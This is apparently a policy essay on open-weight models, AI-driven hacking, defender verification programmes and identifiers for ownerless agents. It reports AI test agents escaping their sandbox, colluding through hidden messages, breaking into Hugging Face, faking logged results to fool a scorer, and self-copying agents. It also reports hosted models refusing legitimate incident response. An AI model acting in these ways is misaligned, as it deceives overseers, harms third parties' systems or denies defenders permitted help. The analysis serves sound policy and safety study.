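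OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) provides better evidence of an attacker switching models. After Western AI services refused to help a Chinese-speaking hacker known as knaithe with offensive tasks, the hacker used DeepSeek, again with Hermes, to find and break into vulnerable systems. DeepSeek also offers its models over the internet, so the hacker may never have downloaded any weights. If so, a ban on publishing weights might have made no difference, because the hacker would have been using a foreign hosted model with weaker safeguards.

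People directed both of these operations. K3 came closer to acting as a rogue agent in August, when it escaped from a test environment onto the open internet. The researcher who reported the escape called K3 "very good at following a goal by any means necessary", as quoted in Khanna (2026), a letter from Representative Ro Khanna to the Commerce Secretary.

To become ownerless, K3 would also have to install itself on another machine, and its size makes that difficult. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten H200 chips. The Qwen model that copied itself across four countries needed one older chip. A rogue agent that depends on stolen machines would therefore be unable to run the best open model on most of them.

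### How far behind open models are

AISI measured the lag by finding older closed models that performed about as well as the new open ones. It used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and a set of simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In the 32-step attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the result from the simulated networks less reliable because it had fewer networks than short tasks. Nobody was defending the networks, so the tests are weak evidence of how attacks on a well-protected company would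 go.

A newer measurement suggests the lag has not kept shrinking. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The two organisations used different tests, so the lag may not have grown since July.

Estimates of general ability vary more. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December, a lag of six months. DeepSeek V4 may not have been the best open model on every test, which may explain part of the difference.

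An agent running on a single stolen machine lags further behind the leading companies. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models of up to a year earlier. Such an agent may therefore be a year behind, compared with perhaps six months for a large criminal group with its own data centre.

### What a delay is worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Suppose that once a closed model gains a new hacking ability, defenders use it to repair software, and that the harm attackers could do with the same ability halves every *m* months. If attackers get the ability after *T* months, the share of the harm that remains, compared with publication on the first day, is

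2^(−*T*/*m*).

Nobody has measured *m*, so the table compares two invented values:

| Lag | Harm that remains if it halves every 6 months | Harm that remains if it halves every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 63% | 89% |
| 6.5 months | 47% | 83% |
| 10 months | 31% | 75% |

A lag of six and a half months, the middle of Epoch AI's latest range, prevents more than half of the harm if defenders are quick and about a sixth if they are slow. A testing rule that adds one month to the lag would reduce the remaining harm by 11% if defenders are quick and 3% if they are slow. If that harm came to $5 billion, the extra month would be worth roughly $550 million or $140 million. Either sum would probably pay for a great deal of testing, but the rule would have this benefit only if it also delayed the best foreign model, because attackers would lose almost nothing if it delayed only the second-best.

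A security fix can also help attackers. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users, so the fixes briefly put those users in more danger. How quickly the harm halves therefore depends on how fast defenders find flaws and how fast people receive and install updates. The lag also helps only the defenders who can use the closed model.

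### Displacement and catastrophic abilities

Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering supervised alternatives could make AI less safe. Some users would turn to unofficial copies, some would come to depend on foreign cloud companies, and some would move to providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people were doing. The burden would be heaviest in poorer countries. Gomes cites research that found only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of them offer GPUs. Elsewhere, an organisation often has to choose between running a small open model on its own server and sending its data abroad.

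His evidence for displacement comes mostly from other restrictions. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show that people evade rules, but neither shows whether limits on open weights would increase harm, and a smuggled chip is much harder to obtain than a downloaded file. The authorities already cannot see people who run open models on their own computers, so a restriction would reduce their view mainly of those who now use open models through a regulated cloud company.

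Gomes wants to put controls into chips instead. New chips would record large training runs and check in periodically with an authority. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, which could prevent an agent from copying itself to other machines. But Gomes accepts that existing chips would remain outside the system for years. These include the chip that ran the self-copying Qwen model, which went on sale in 2020.

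Others think some abilities are too dangerous to publish. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI, who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Either could be right about hacking, depending on how many organisations have the staff to install such a system.

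Amodei gives the example of biology, where a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He doesn't claim to know that biology will turn out this way, and wants tests to check this before a model is released.

Suppose that publishing such a model creates a 1% chance of catastrophe every month until a defence is ready, three years after the ability first appears. Publishing immediately would create a 30% chance of catastrophe, and a six-month delay would reduce that to 26%. If the catastrophe cost $1 trillion, the reduction would be worth about $43 billion, far more than any plausible cost of testing. But waiting for the defence would avoid the whole 30%, so such an ability justifies withholding the weights for years rather than months. That would work only if every developer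 able to build such a model agreed to wait and nobody stole the weights. Amodei thinks China might cooperate because preventing biological attacks is in its interest too.

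## Usage restrictions that blocked the defenders: the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, a company was investigating a break-in by AI agents that OpenAI had been testing. Hosted models hindered the investigation by refusing to help with hacking.

### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each of its 898 tasks requires an agent to turn a known flaw in a program into a working exploit. To find the limit of the models' abilities, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block such work for customers. The agents ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service.

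No model has solved 198 of the tasks, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did next. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages through the shared service. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers.

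The agents reached the internet on 8 July through a flaw in the shared service. They then found login details that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's internal systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, but they also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

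Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers to the test, as both companies thought. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to generate answers that the test would accept. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

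### Who noticed

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents found another flaw within a day.

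Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff investigated their own systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

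### The refusals

Hugging Face's responders had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to learn which passwords the agents had taken and which machines they had entered. They first sent the logs to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused much of the work.

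The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Because they ran the model on their own hardware, they did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while the safeguards blocked the company's own investigation. But it also wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to test a capable open model before they need one. David Sacks went further, saying there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (quoted in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle*).

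The refusals occurred because the log of an attack contains the same commands as the attack, and a classifier given only the text has little evidence to distinguish the two. Telling the model that the request comes from a responder doesn't help much, since an attacker could make the same claim.

Anthropic also had a recent reason to be strict. The US government had restricted Fable in June after someone reported a *jailbreak*, a way around its safeguards against hacking. When the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic said it was working with other companies on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Quartz (2026) lists the scale's four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that ability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. All four concern help that might reach an attacker, so a company that judged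 its safeguards only by this scale would have no reason to reduce mistaken refusals.

### What the refusals cost

This is a clear example of *D* in the inequality, the extra harm from hampering defenders, though the harm was probably small in this case. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, so the refusals delayed its understanding of the attack rather than its discovery. It has not published how much time it lost. It also had an excellent substitute in a strong model released only the month before, along with suitable hardware and staff who work with open models every day.

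A hospital with two IT staff and no GPUs would have had a harder time, because it might have had to rent machines and learn to run an unfamiliar model while the intruder was still in its systems. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running their first commands on one machine to having administrator control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. At that speed, an afternoon's delay could let an intruder reach patient records it would otherwise never have found.

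The intrusion is much weaker evidence for the futility claim. OpenAI had switched its safeguards off, so this was not a case of a safeguard failing to stop a customer. It therefore can't show how many criminals give up, or do less damage, when a hosted model refuses to help them.

### Agents from a law-abiding developer

When Hugging Face published its account, it suspected that the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an open model without safeguards. If either had been true, a new duty on AI developers might have achieved little. But the agents belonged to OpenAI, a well-known American company that follows regulations, and ran on hardware it controlled. After the discovery, OpenAI stopped the tests, shut down the main model involved and locked away its weights, which would have been impossible with an open model.

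In this intrusion, the danger came from a compliant company, whereas the argument against controls is based on the assumption that nearly everyone who obeys a rule was already harmless. A duty to contain and monitor test agents would have fallen on that company, and the agents could not have avoided the duty by switching suppliers.

OpenAI's technical report argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It describes three of them:

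- *Classifiers* would have flagged the agents' work on the ExploitGym tasks as high-risk.
- *The standard instructions and harness* for its coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than a hundredth of its previous level.
- *An automatic reviewer*, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined.

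The classifier result is less reassuring than it seems because ExploitGym's tasks require exploits. A classifier that detects exploits would also have flagged an agent that stayed in its sandbox and did exactly as OpenAI asked. Anthropic's safeguards had the same problem with Hugging Face's logs. The other two results are more useful because they concern what an agent does to other people's systems, but OpenAI calls both preliminary. Wijk and colleagues did not check them because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not cover how well safeguards work.

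A law requiring developers to keep every commercial safeguard on during tests would also defeat the purpose of the tests, which is to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Monitoring does not have this drawback. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Nobody stopped the run on 27 June despite the alert. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A legal duty could require the same of every developer, including those that have not had a similar incident.

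Wijk and colleagues found reasons both to trust such monitoring and to doubt it. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so a monitor that read this reasoning would have found much to report. They joined in anyway because they thought the results would be useful to the group and they tended to help other agents. But the agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions to deceive the automatic scorer. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained commands whose recorded results the agents had faked, though the fakes the researchers noticed were all small tests. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it saw affected the logs its monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with the faked results in the transcripts unless the monitors use a different record.

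The three researchers who conducted the investigation had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a warning from researchers that better containment may not be enough as agents become more skilful at escaping. Developers can also change how they train models, and only they can correct faulty rewards before a model exists. OpenAI found that during training it had sometimes rewarded the main model for cheating and for probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on.

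Other law-abiding developers have had similar trouble. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many were presumably much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. Because METR counted only major developers' agents, the figure doesn't show what share of all rogue agents come from these companies. Still, it suggests that imposing duties on a few developers would cover a recurring source of rogue agents.

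Existing law is poorly suited to these cases. Schneier, who had concluded that controls on AI are futile, asked why the government was not prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that Robert Morris released in 1988. Morris was convicted even though he had not meant to cause damage, but he did intend his program to enter other people's computers. Apparently nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's. A rule requiring developers to contain their agents would not depend on proving intent.

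But such a rule would do nothing about foreign developers or criminals with open models, so defenders would still need good tools.

### Verified access for defenders

Providers mainly respond to mistaken refusals by checking who a customer is and relaxing the safeguards for those they approve. A hypothetical example shows why this could help. Suppose one in 100 requests containing attack code comes from an attacker, who would do $50,000 of damage with the model's help. If the attacker could do 80% of that damage with an open model, blocking the request prevents $10,000 of harm. But if the classifier also blocks the other 99 requests, all from defenders who each lose $200 worth of time, they lose $19,800 in total, and the safeguard does more harm than good.

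Now suppose the provider has verified 90% of the defenders and lets their requests through. The loss to defenders falls to $1,980. Even if one attacker in ten also gets verified, the safeguard still prevents an average of $9,000 of harm per 100 requests. That leaves about $7,000 to pay for verification.

Such programmes existed before the intrusion. In April, OpenAI was preparing to expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic gave its strongest hacking model, Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organisations. Its broader verification programme covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet families, according to an earlier version of its help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Verification would therefore not have unlocked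 Fable, one of the models that refused Hugging Face's requests.

On the earlier page, Anthropic promises a decision within two business days. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday 13 July, when it cut off the agents, Anthropic could have waited until Wednesday to reply and still kept that promise. Decisions can come faster. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher describes how Claude blocked a request in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher's application that afternoon. But a company under attack can't count on a quick reply because one researcher got one on an ordinary day.

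OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the intrusion, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July. Anthropic made broader changes. By October it had opened its verification programme to Mythos models and divided it into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
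| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but often longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Defense Access covers the kind of work Hugging Face was trying to do, and independent researchers can now get it. But the two-day wait is nearly four times as long as the agents needed to gain control of several groups of machines. The programme mainly helps organisations that join before an attack, and those tend to have a security team that reads about such programmes.

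Small organisations often hire an outside firm to respond to a break-in. Anthropic's approval normally covers only work on the applicant's own systems, so a firm that serves clients needs a second approval, which takes about a week. The firm can get the second approval in advance, but until it does, its staff may face the same refusals that Hugging Face did. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work after approval.

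Some defenders can't meet the conditions. Applicants need a paid account, and individuals must show government-issued photo identification. Most participants have to let Anthropic retain their data, which is a problem when a log contains many stolen passwords. Organisations must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. This excludes charities that have never done either, even though they may particularly need help.

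The rule on keys is justified because a rogue agent could get verified access by stealing one. OpenAI's agents found 14 working sets of Hugging Face login details in a single public dataset. A stolen key to a verified account would be more useful than an ordinary one because the model refuses fewer requests. If keys expire after seven days, a thief can use one for a week at most. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

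Another approach is to give defenders a powerful model's output without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have Mythos scan their own code for flaws and suggest repairs, and that security companies would build the model into their products. An attacker who gets into such a product might receive a list of repairs, but could not simply ask for an exploit. Code scanning would not have helped Hugging Face read its logs, though a security company's product for investigating break-ins might have.

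The restricted release in April makes more sense for repairing software than for responding to attacks. If one of the 40 organisations fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people without access to Mythos. But that organisation's access doesn't help a company outside the group analyse an intrusion into its own network. In August, Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which supports more of these repairs.

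Rob T. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published with help from Hugging Face's responders. Writing for SANS, a security training organisation, he doubts that verification can be a company's emergency plan and recommends a tested open model instead. Verified customers still depend on their provider, and verification would not have kept Fable running in June. If governments restricted open models, responders would lose this backup, and each mistaken refusal by a hosted model would do more damage.

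## Identifiers for agents that nobody owns

Verification programmes like Anthropic's check the person or company behind an account. An ownerless agent has nobody behind it, but banks and shops could still turn it away if they required each agent to have its own identifier. The more the agent needs from them, the more this would hinder it.

### What an agent needs to keep itself running

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give four conditions for an agent that can sustain itself:

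- It works without a human watching over it in real time.
- It gets enough money or computing power to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
- It can copy or move itself between machines, so no single company can easily shut it down.
- It changes its methods when prices, rules or defences change.

To support itself, the agent has to earn at least what it spends on running its model, tools, cloud machines, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. An A100, the chip that ran the self-copying Qwen model, rents for $168 to $336 a week. The blogging agent's earnings would therefore have come close to covering one rented chip, but not its other expenses as well.

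An agent with money but only one machine still depends on that machine's owner. It becomes hard to eliminate when new copies start faster than people shut the old ones down, which is the same condition as *r* exceeding *k* in the model of stolen machines.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no agent that met all four conditions. They relied partly on a 2025 test in which agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects, but agents have improved considerably since. They also expect early self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developers, who would want some of the profit. A developer who can empty the wallet has some control over the agent, so such an agent is not ownerless.

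### Spore.fun and the people who kept it going

The best-documented attempt at self-sustaining agents is Spore.fun, which a team at the company Phala launched in December 2024. Phala advertises that Spore.fun's agents "evolve without human intervention".

Each agent runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. The agent issues its own cryptocurrency token, promotes it on the social network X, and uses the proceeds to rent its machine. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent creates offspring with slightly altered settings. If the value stays below that for too long, for example 14 days, the agent deletes itself.

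For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the agents for four months and interviewed the developers. The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

People supported the agents at nearly every stage. Speculators funded them by buying the tokens, and *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that token holders voted on the offspring's traits. Traders known as snipers wiped out an early generation by buying up new tokens the moment they appeared. The developers had to rewrite the launch procedure twice, and they could end any agent with a kill switch.

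Hu and Rong (2026) later wrote in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that Spore.fun's creators cannot terminate the agents. This conflicts with the earlier account, which is better evidence for 2025 because it draws on interviews with the people who could shut the agents down.

Even an agent without a kill switch would have depended on X. In an earlier experiment, Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, the developers generated an account's password inside a sealed processor and left the account without a phone number, so that they could not reset the password and take over. But as Hu and Rong point out in their case study, X requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools. That rule obstructs this way of making an ownerless agent, though X presumably did not write it with such agents in mind.

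### Nobody to punish

A human fraudster risks a fine or prison. A court can't imprison an ownerless agent, and there is no owner to fine. Deleting one copy of the agent is a weaker threat than prison, because another copy with the same goal may carry on elsewhere. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the European Union's AI Act assumes regulators can divide responsibility among clearly defined human roles, and that this assumption becomes brittle when agents act and adapt by themselves.

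Punishment matters mainly as a threat, though, and a control can work without threatening anyone:

- *Deterrence* makes an offence less attractive by attaching a penalty to it.
- *Exclusion* denies an offender services, such as a bank account or a rented machine.
- *Removal* stops the offender physically, by switching off a machine or deleting a program.

The lack of an owner mainly defeats deterrence. A bank can refuse a payment, and a data centre can cut the power, without knowing who owns an agent or whether it can be deterred. A sealed processor stops the machine's owner from reading or altering the program, but the owner can still unplug the machine. Removing an ownerless agent is harder in one respect, because police would have to find its copies one by one. When they arrest the operator of a network of hacked computers, they may obtain the passwords that control all of them.

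The law can still deter people from releasing such agents. Qu and colleagues want to hold liable anyone who materially enables or profits from one, but they doubt that this would stop people who act anonymously or out of ideology. The threat of liability also ends when the person dies. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that keep trading after their owners die.

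Tornado Cash, which is not an AI system, shows how differently the three kinds of control can perform. It is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, and nobody can alter or switch off its core code. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running. American sanctions had more effect because intermediaries obeyed them, and the money passing through the program fell sharply as a result, according to Hu and Rong.

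Hu and Rong conclude from such cases that rules addressed to people cannot govern systems of this kind, and that limits have to be built into the networks they run on. But the sanctions were addressed to people, and they worked, as far as they did, because law-abiding companies followed them.

The legal basis for exclusion can be weak, however. In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable code, because the law allowed it to block only property and nobody could own the code. A legislature that wants banks to refuse ownerless agents would need to write a law that applies even when there is no owner.

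### How an identifier would work

To refuse an agent, a company first has to recognise it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an identifier for each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent. It would work like this:

1. The company that runs the agent issues the ID, a unique string of characters with a digital signature that others can't forge.
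2. The ID carries or links to information about the agent, such as its safety documentation, past incidents, and the agent that created it. It may also link to the user's legal identity, which only certain authorities could see.
3. The agent's software attaches the ID to its requests to websites, banks and other agents.
4. The recipient checks the signature, and checks that the ID belongs to this agent and isn't a copy of another agent's.
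5. The recipient grants, limits or refuses access. If the agent misbehaves, the recipient can block the ID and alert the issuer, who can shut the agent down.

Suppose a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates fifty others to make them. The phone company would have fifty IDs that all lead back to the first agent, so investigators could trace the whole operation from one complaint.

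In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) liken linking an agent to a legal person to putting a licence plate on a car. They also suggest separate *agent channels*, which a website could close during an outbreak of malicious agents without disrupting human visitors.

The 2024 paper advises against requiring IDs everywhere. Agents without one should still be able to use most services, perhaps with a limit on how many requests they can make. The paper favours requirements where an agent could do a lot of damage, for example when it moves large sums of money or contacts people.

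An ownerless agent that runs open weights has no company to issue its ID. A bank that refuses agents without an ID doesn't need rogue agents to have one. Hu and Rong see the lack of an issuer as a basic flaw in the proposal, which it would be if the aim were to label every agent.

It is harder to tell which visitors are agents. If a website demands IDs only from agents, an agent can avoid the demand by posing as a human. The usual test is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle or behaviour check meant to be easy for people and hard for software, but Chan and colleagues describe these tests as unreliable. A website that wants to keep out every unregistered agent therefore has to ask human visitors to prove they are human.

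An ID is also only as trustworthy as its issuer. The 2025 paper gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Research in 2009 found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those it didn't.

### What companies had built by late 2026

Companies were building parts of such a system during 2026, mostly so that agents could shop and do business. In April, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) presented an open framework called the "Know Your Agent Operating System". In August, McConvey's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (2026) reported on plans to use the EU's digital identity wallets, which belong to people and businesses, as a basis for trust in agents.

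In September, Nvidia released a safety platform that controls an agent's identity and what it may do, with optional hardware monitoring (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*). *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) described other groups working on ways for a human to approve an agent's actions. On 10 November, the Linux Foundation (2026) took on the Agent Name Service, which verifies agents with the domain names and certificates that websites already use. Eleven organisations supported it.

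None of this was a working barrier. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. He wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it was still unresolved who is really behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it.

These systems also prove different things. An ordinary website certificate shows that someone controls a domain name, and a fraudulent shop can have one too. An ownerless agent could probably buy a domain and get a certificate for it. The certificate would help others recognise the agent next time, but they still wouldn't know whether to trust the agent or whom to sue.

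### Ball's case for lawful ownerless agents

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that ownerless agents are inevitable and that governments should not ban all of them. He wants every agent to have a persistent identifier, like a Social Security number. An agent that works for a person would have to be traceable to that person, at least for many transactions. Human users would need unique identifiers too.

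Agents without a human user could also have identifiers. They could work and trade as long as they obeyed the law. If they committed crimes, they would lose access to the legitimate economy and to any assets that others could freeze. Ball would still bar ownerless agents from some activities, such as buying property or operating construction equipment.

He argues that a total ban would deny harmless agents any lawful way to earn a living and push them towards crime. He compares such a ban to the War on Drugs, which he says made the problems of the drug trade worse. In Hirschman's terms, this is a perversity argument.

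Ball has doubts about his own plan. He thinks an identity system led by the US government would probably fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes. He also thinks the organisation best placed to build one may not exist yet.

### Would an agent respond to the incentive?

Ball's plan restores deterrence by putting the agent's reputation and money at risk, since the agent can't go to prison. Even if an agent has no feelings, losing its income would hinder any long-term goal that requires computing power.

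Suppose that an agent can make a profit of *w* a week from lawful work or *c* from crime. If it turns to crime, it has a chance *p* each week of going on the blacklist, which would cost it *V*. Lawful work is the better choice if

*p·V* > *c* − *w*.

If lawful work pays $100 a week, crime pays $1,000 and the chance of detection is 5% (all invented figures), *V* has to exceed $18,000 to deter crime. But *V* can't be much more than the cost of a new identity plus whatever money the authorities can freeze. If a new identity costs $500 and the agent keeps its savings out of reach, the expected penalty is $25 a week, far less than the extra $900 from crime. The incentive therefore works only if identities are hard to replace.

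Identifiers are difficult to design for agents that can be copied. If every copy can get its own identifier, new identities are easy to get, and one copy can work honestly while another steals. If all copies share an identifier, one theft ruins the reputation of every copy. Ball considers a version of the shared identifier in which crimes by one model's ownerless agents could put every ownerless agent running that model on the blacklist. The total penalty would be very large, but the agent that commits the crime would bear only a small part of it and might not care about the rest.

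Ball's wage forecast also weakens his argument. He expects competition among agents to push pay for simple online work down to subsistence level, and he says crime is sometimes a high-margin business. Lawful status would then be worth little to an agent that could make more by stealing.

In July, when OpenAI's agents expected to be disqualified for cheating, they looked for ways to fool the scorer. They stood to lose only a test score, not a livelihood, but their reaction suggests that a penalty may teach an agent to hide misconduct rather than avoid it.

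Incentives can also shape a population of agents that never reason about incentives. Agents that fail to cover their costs stop running, and those that find a profitable method continue. If crime is profitable and honest work isn't, most of the agents still running will be committing crimes, whatever their developers intended.

The comparison with drugs also fails here, because people who want drugs still exist after a ban, but an agent that can't pay for a machine disappears. A ban could raise the share of ownerless agents that commit crimes while reducing the number that do. Suppose 2,000 agents would exist if they were legal, 5% of them criminal, and only 100 would survive a ban, half of them criminal. The ban would cut the number of criminal agents from 100 to 50. But if 300 survived and half were criminal, the ban would raise the number to 150. Nobody has data on which scenario is closer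 to the truth, so Ball's prediction is plausible but unproven.

### Who registers, and who gets around the check

Registration would take most users of hosted agents very little effort, because the provider could attach an ID automatically. People who run open models on their own machines would have to get an ID themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that these users might lose access to services or have to switch to a hosted agent, and suggest issuing IDs through a free, automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites.

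Having people prove they are human could cost much more. If 100 million people each spent five minutes on it, and their time was worth $20 an hour, the total would be about $167 million. Nearly all of those people would be harmless, as the burden claim predicts.

A rogue agent could steal or borrow another agent's ID, or deal only with sellers who don't check IDs. It could also hire a person to act for it. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where agents already hire people for physical tasks. Hu and Fangting describe a speculative scenario in which an agent buys proof-of-personhood credentials and pays people to sit for its identity scans, until the records show a verified human owner who doesn't exist.

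Checks by banks, shops and cloud providers still have an effect, because they don't depend on the agent's honesty or consent. A stolen ID stops working once its issuer cancels it, provided sellers check for cancellations. If the agent hires a person, that restores some of the deterrence lost because the agent has no owner. An agent that avoids every seller who checks is limited to what the others offer.

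An agent without an ID can still rent a GPU from an anonymous market, run on a stolen machine or break into a computer. Excluding agents without IDs matters more when they need something that only a few careful sellers provide, such as 10,000 fast chips in one place or made-to-order DNA. Exclusion can also make stolen money harder to spend. The companies that issue *stablecoins*, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, can freeze coins in a particular wallet, though nobody can do the same with bitcoin.

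Qu and colleagues expect ownerless agents to exist despite centralised control because, they write, such control "affects prevalence, not existence". For fraud and theft, however, prevalence determines the damage, so a check that halves the number of agents may be well worth having. It is worth much less against a catastrophe that a single agent could cause.

### Anonymous speech

The heaviest burden may fall on people who have good reason not to give their names. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. An agent's ID can identify its user even if it contains no name, because a record of which services the agent used, and when, may be enough to work out who the user is.

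Ball wants to protect anonymous social-media accounts but not anonymous access to large amounts of computing power or anonymous orders for synthetic DNA. That division makes sense for purchases, since few honest buyers need to hide from the seller, but it is harder to apply to messages. According to the 2024 paper, contacting people is one of the uses for which IDs are most justified, because an agent that can persuade people can get them to act for it. But a whistleblower writing to a journalist is also contacting someone, and may need to stay anonymous.

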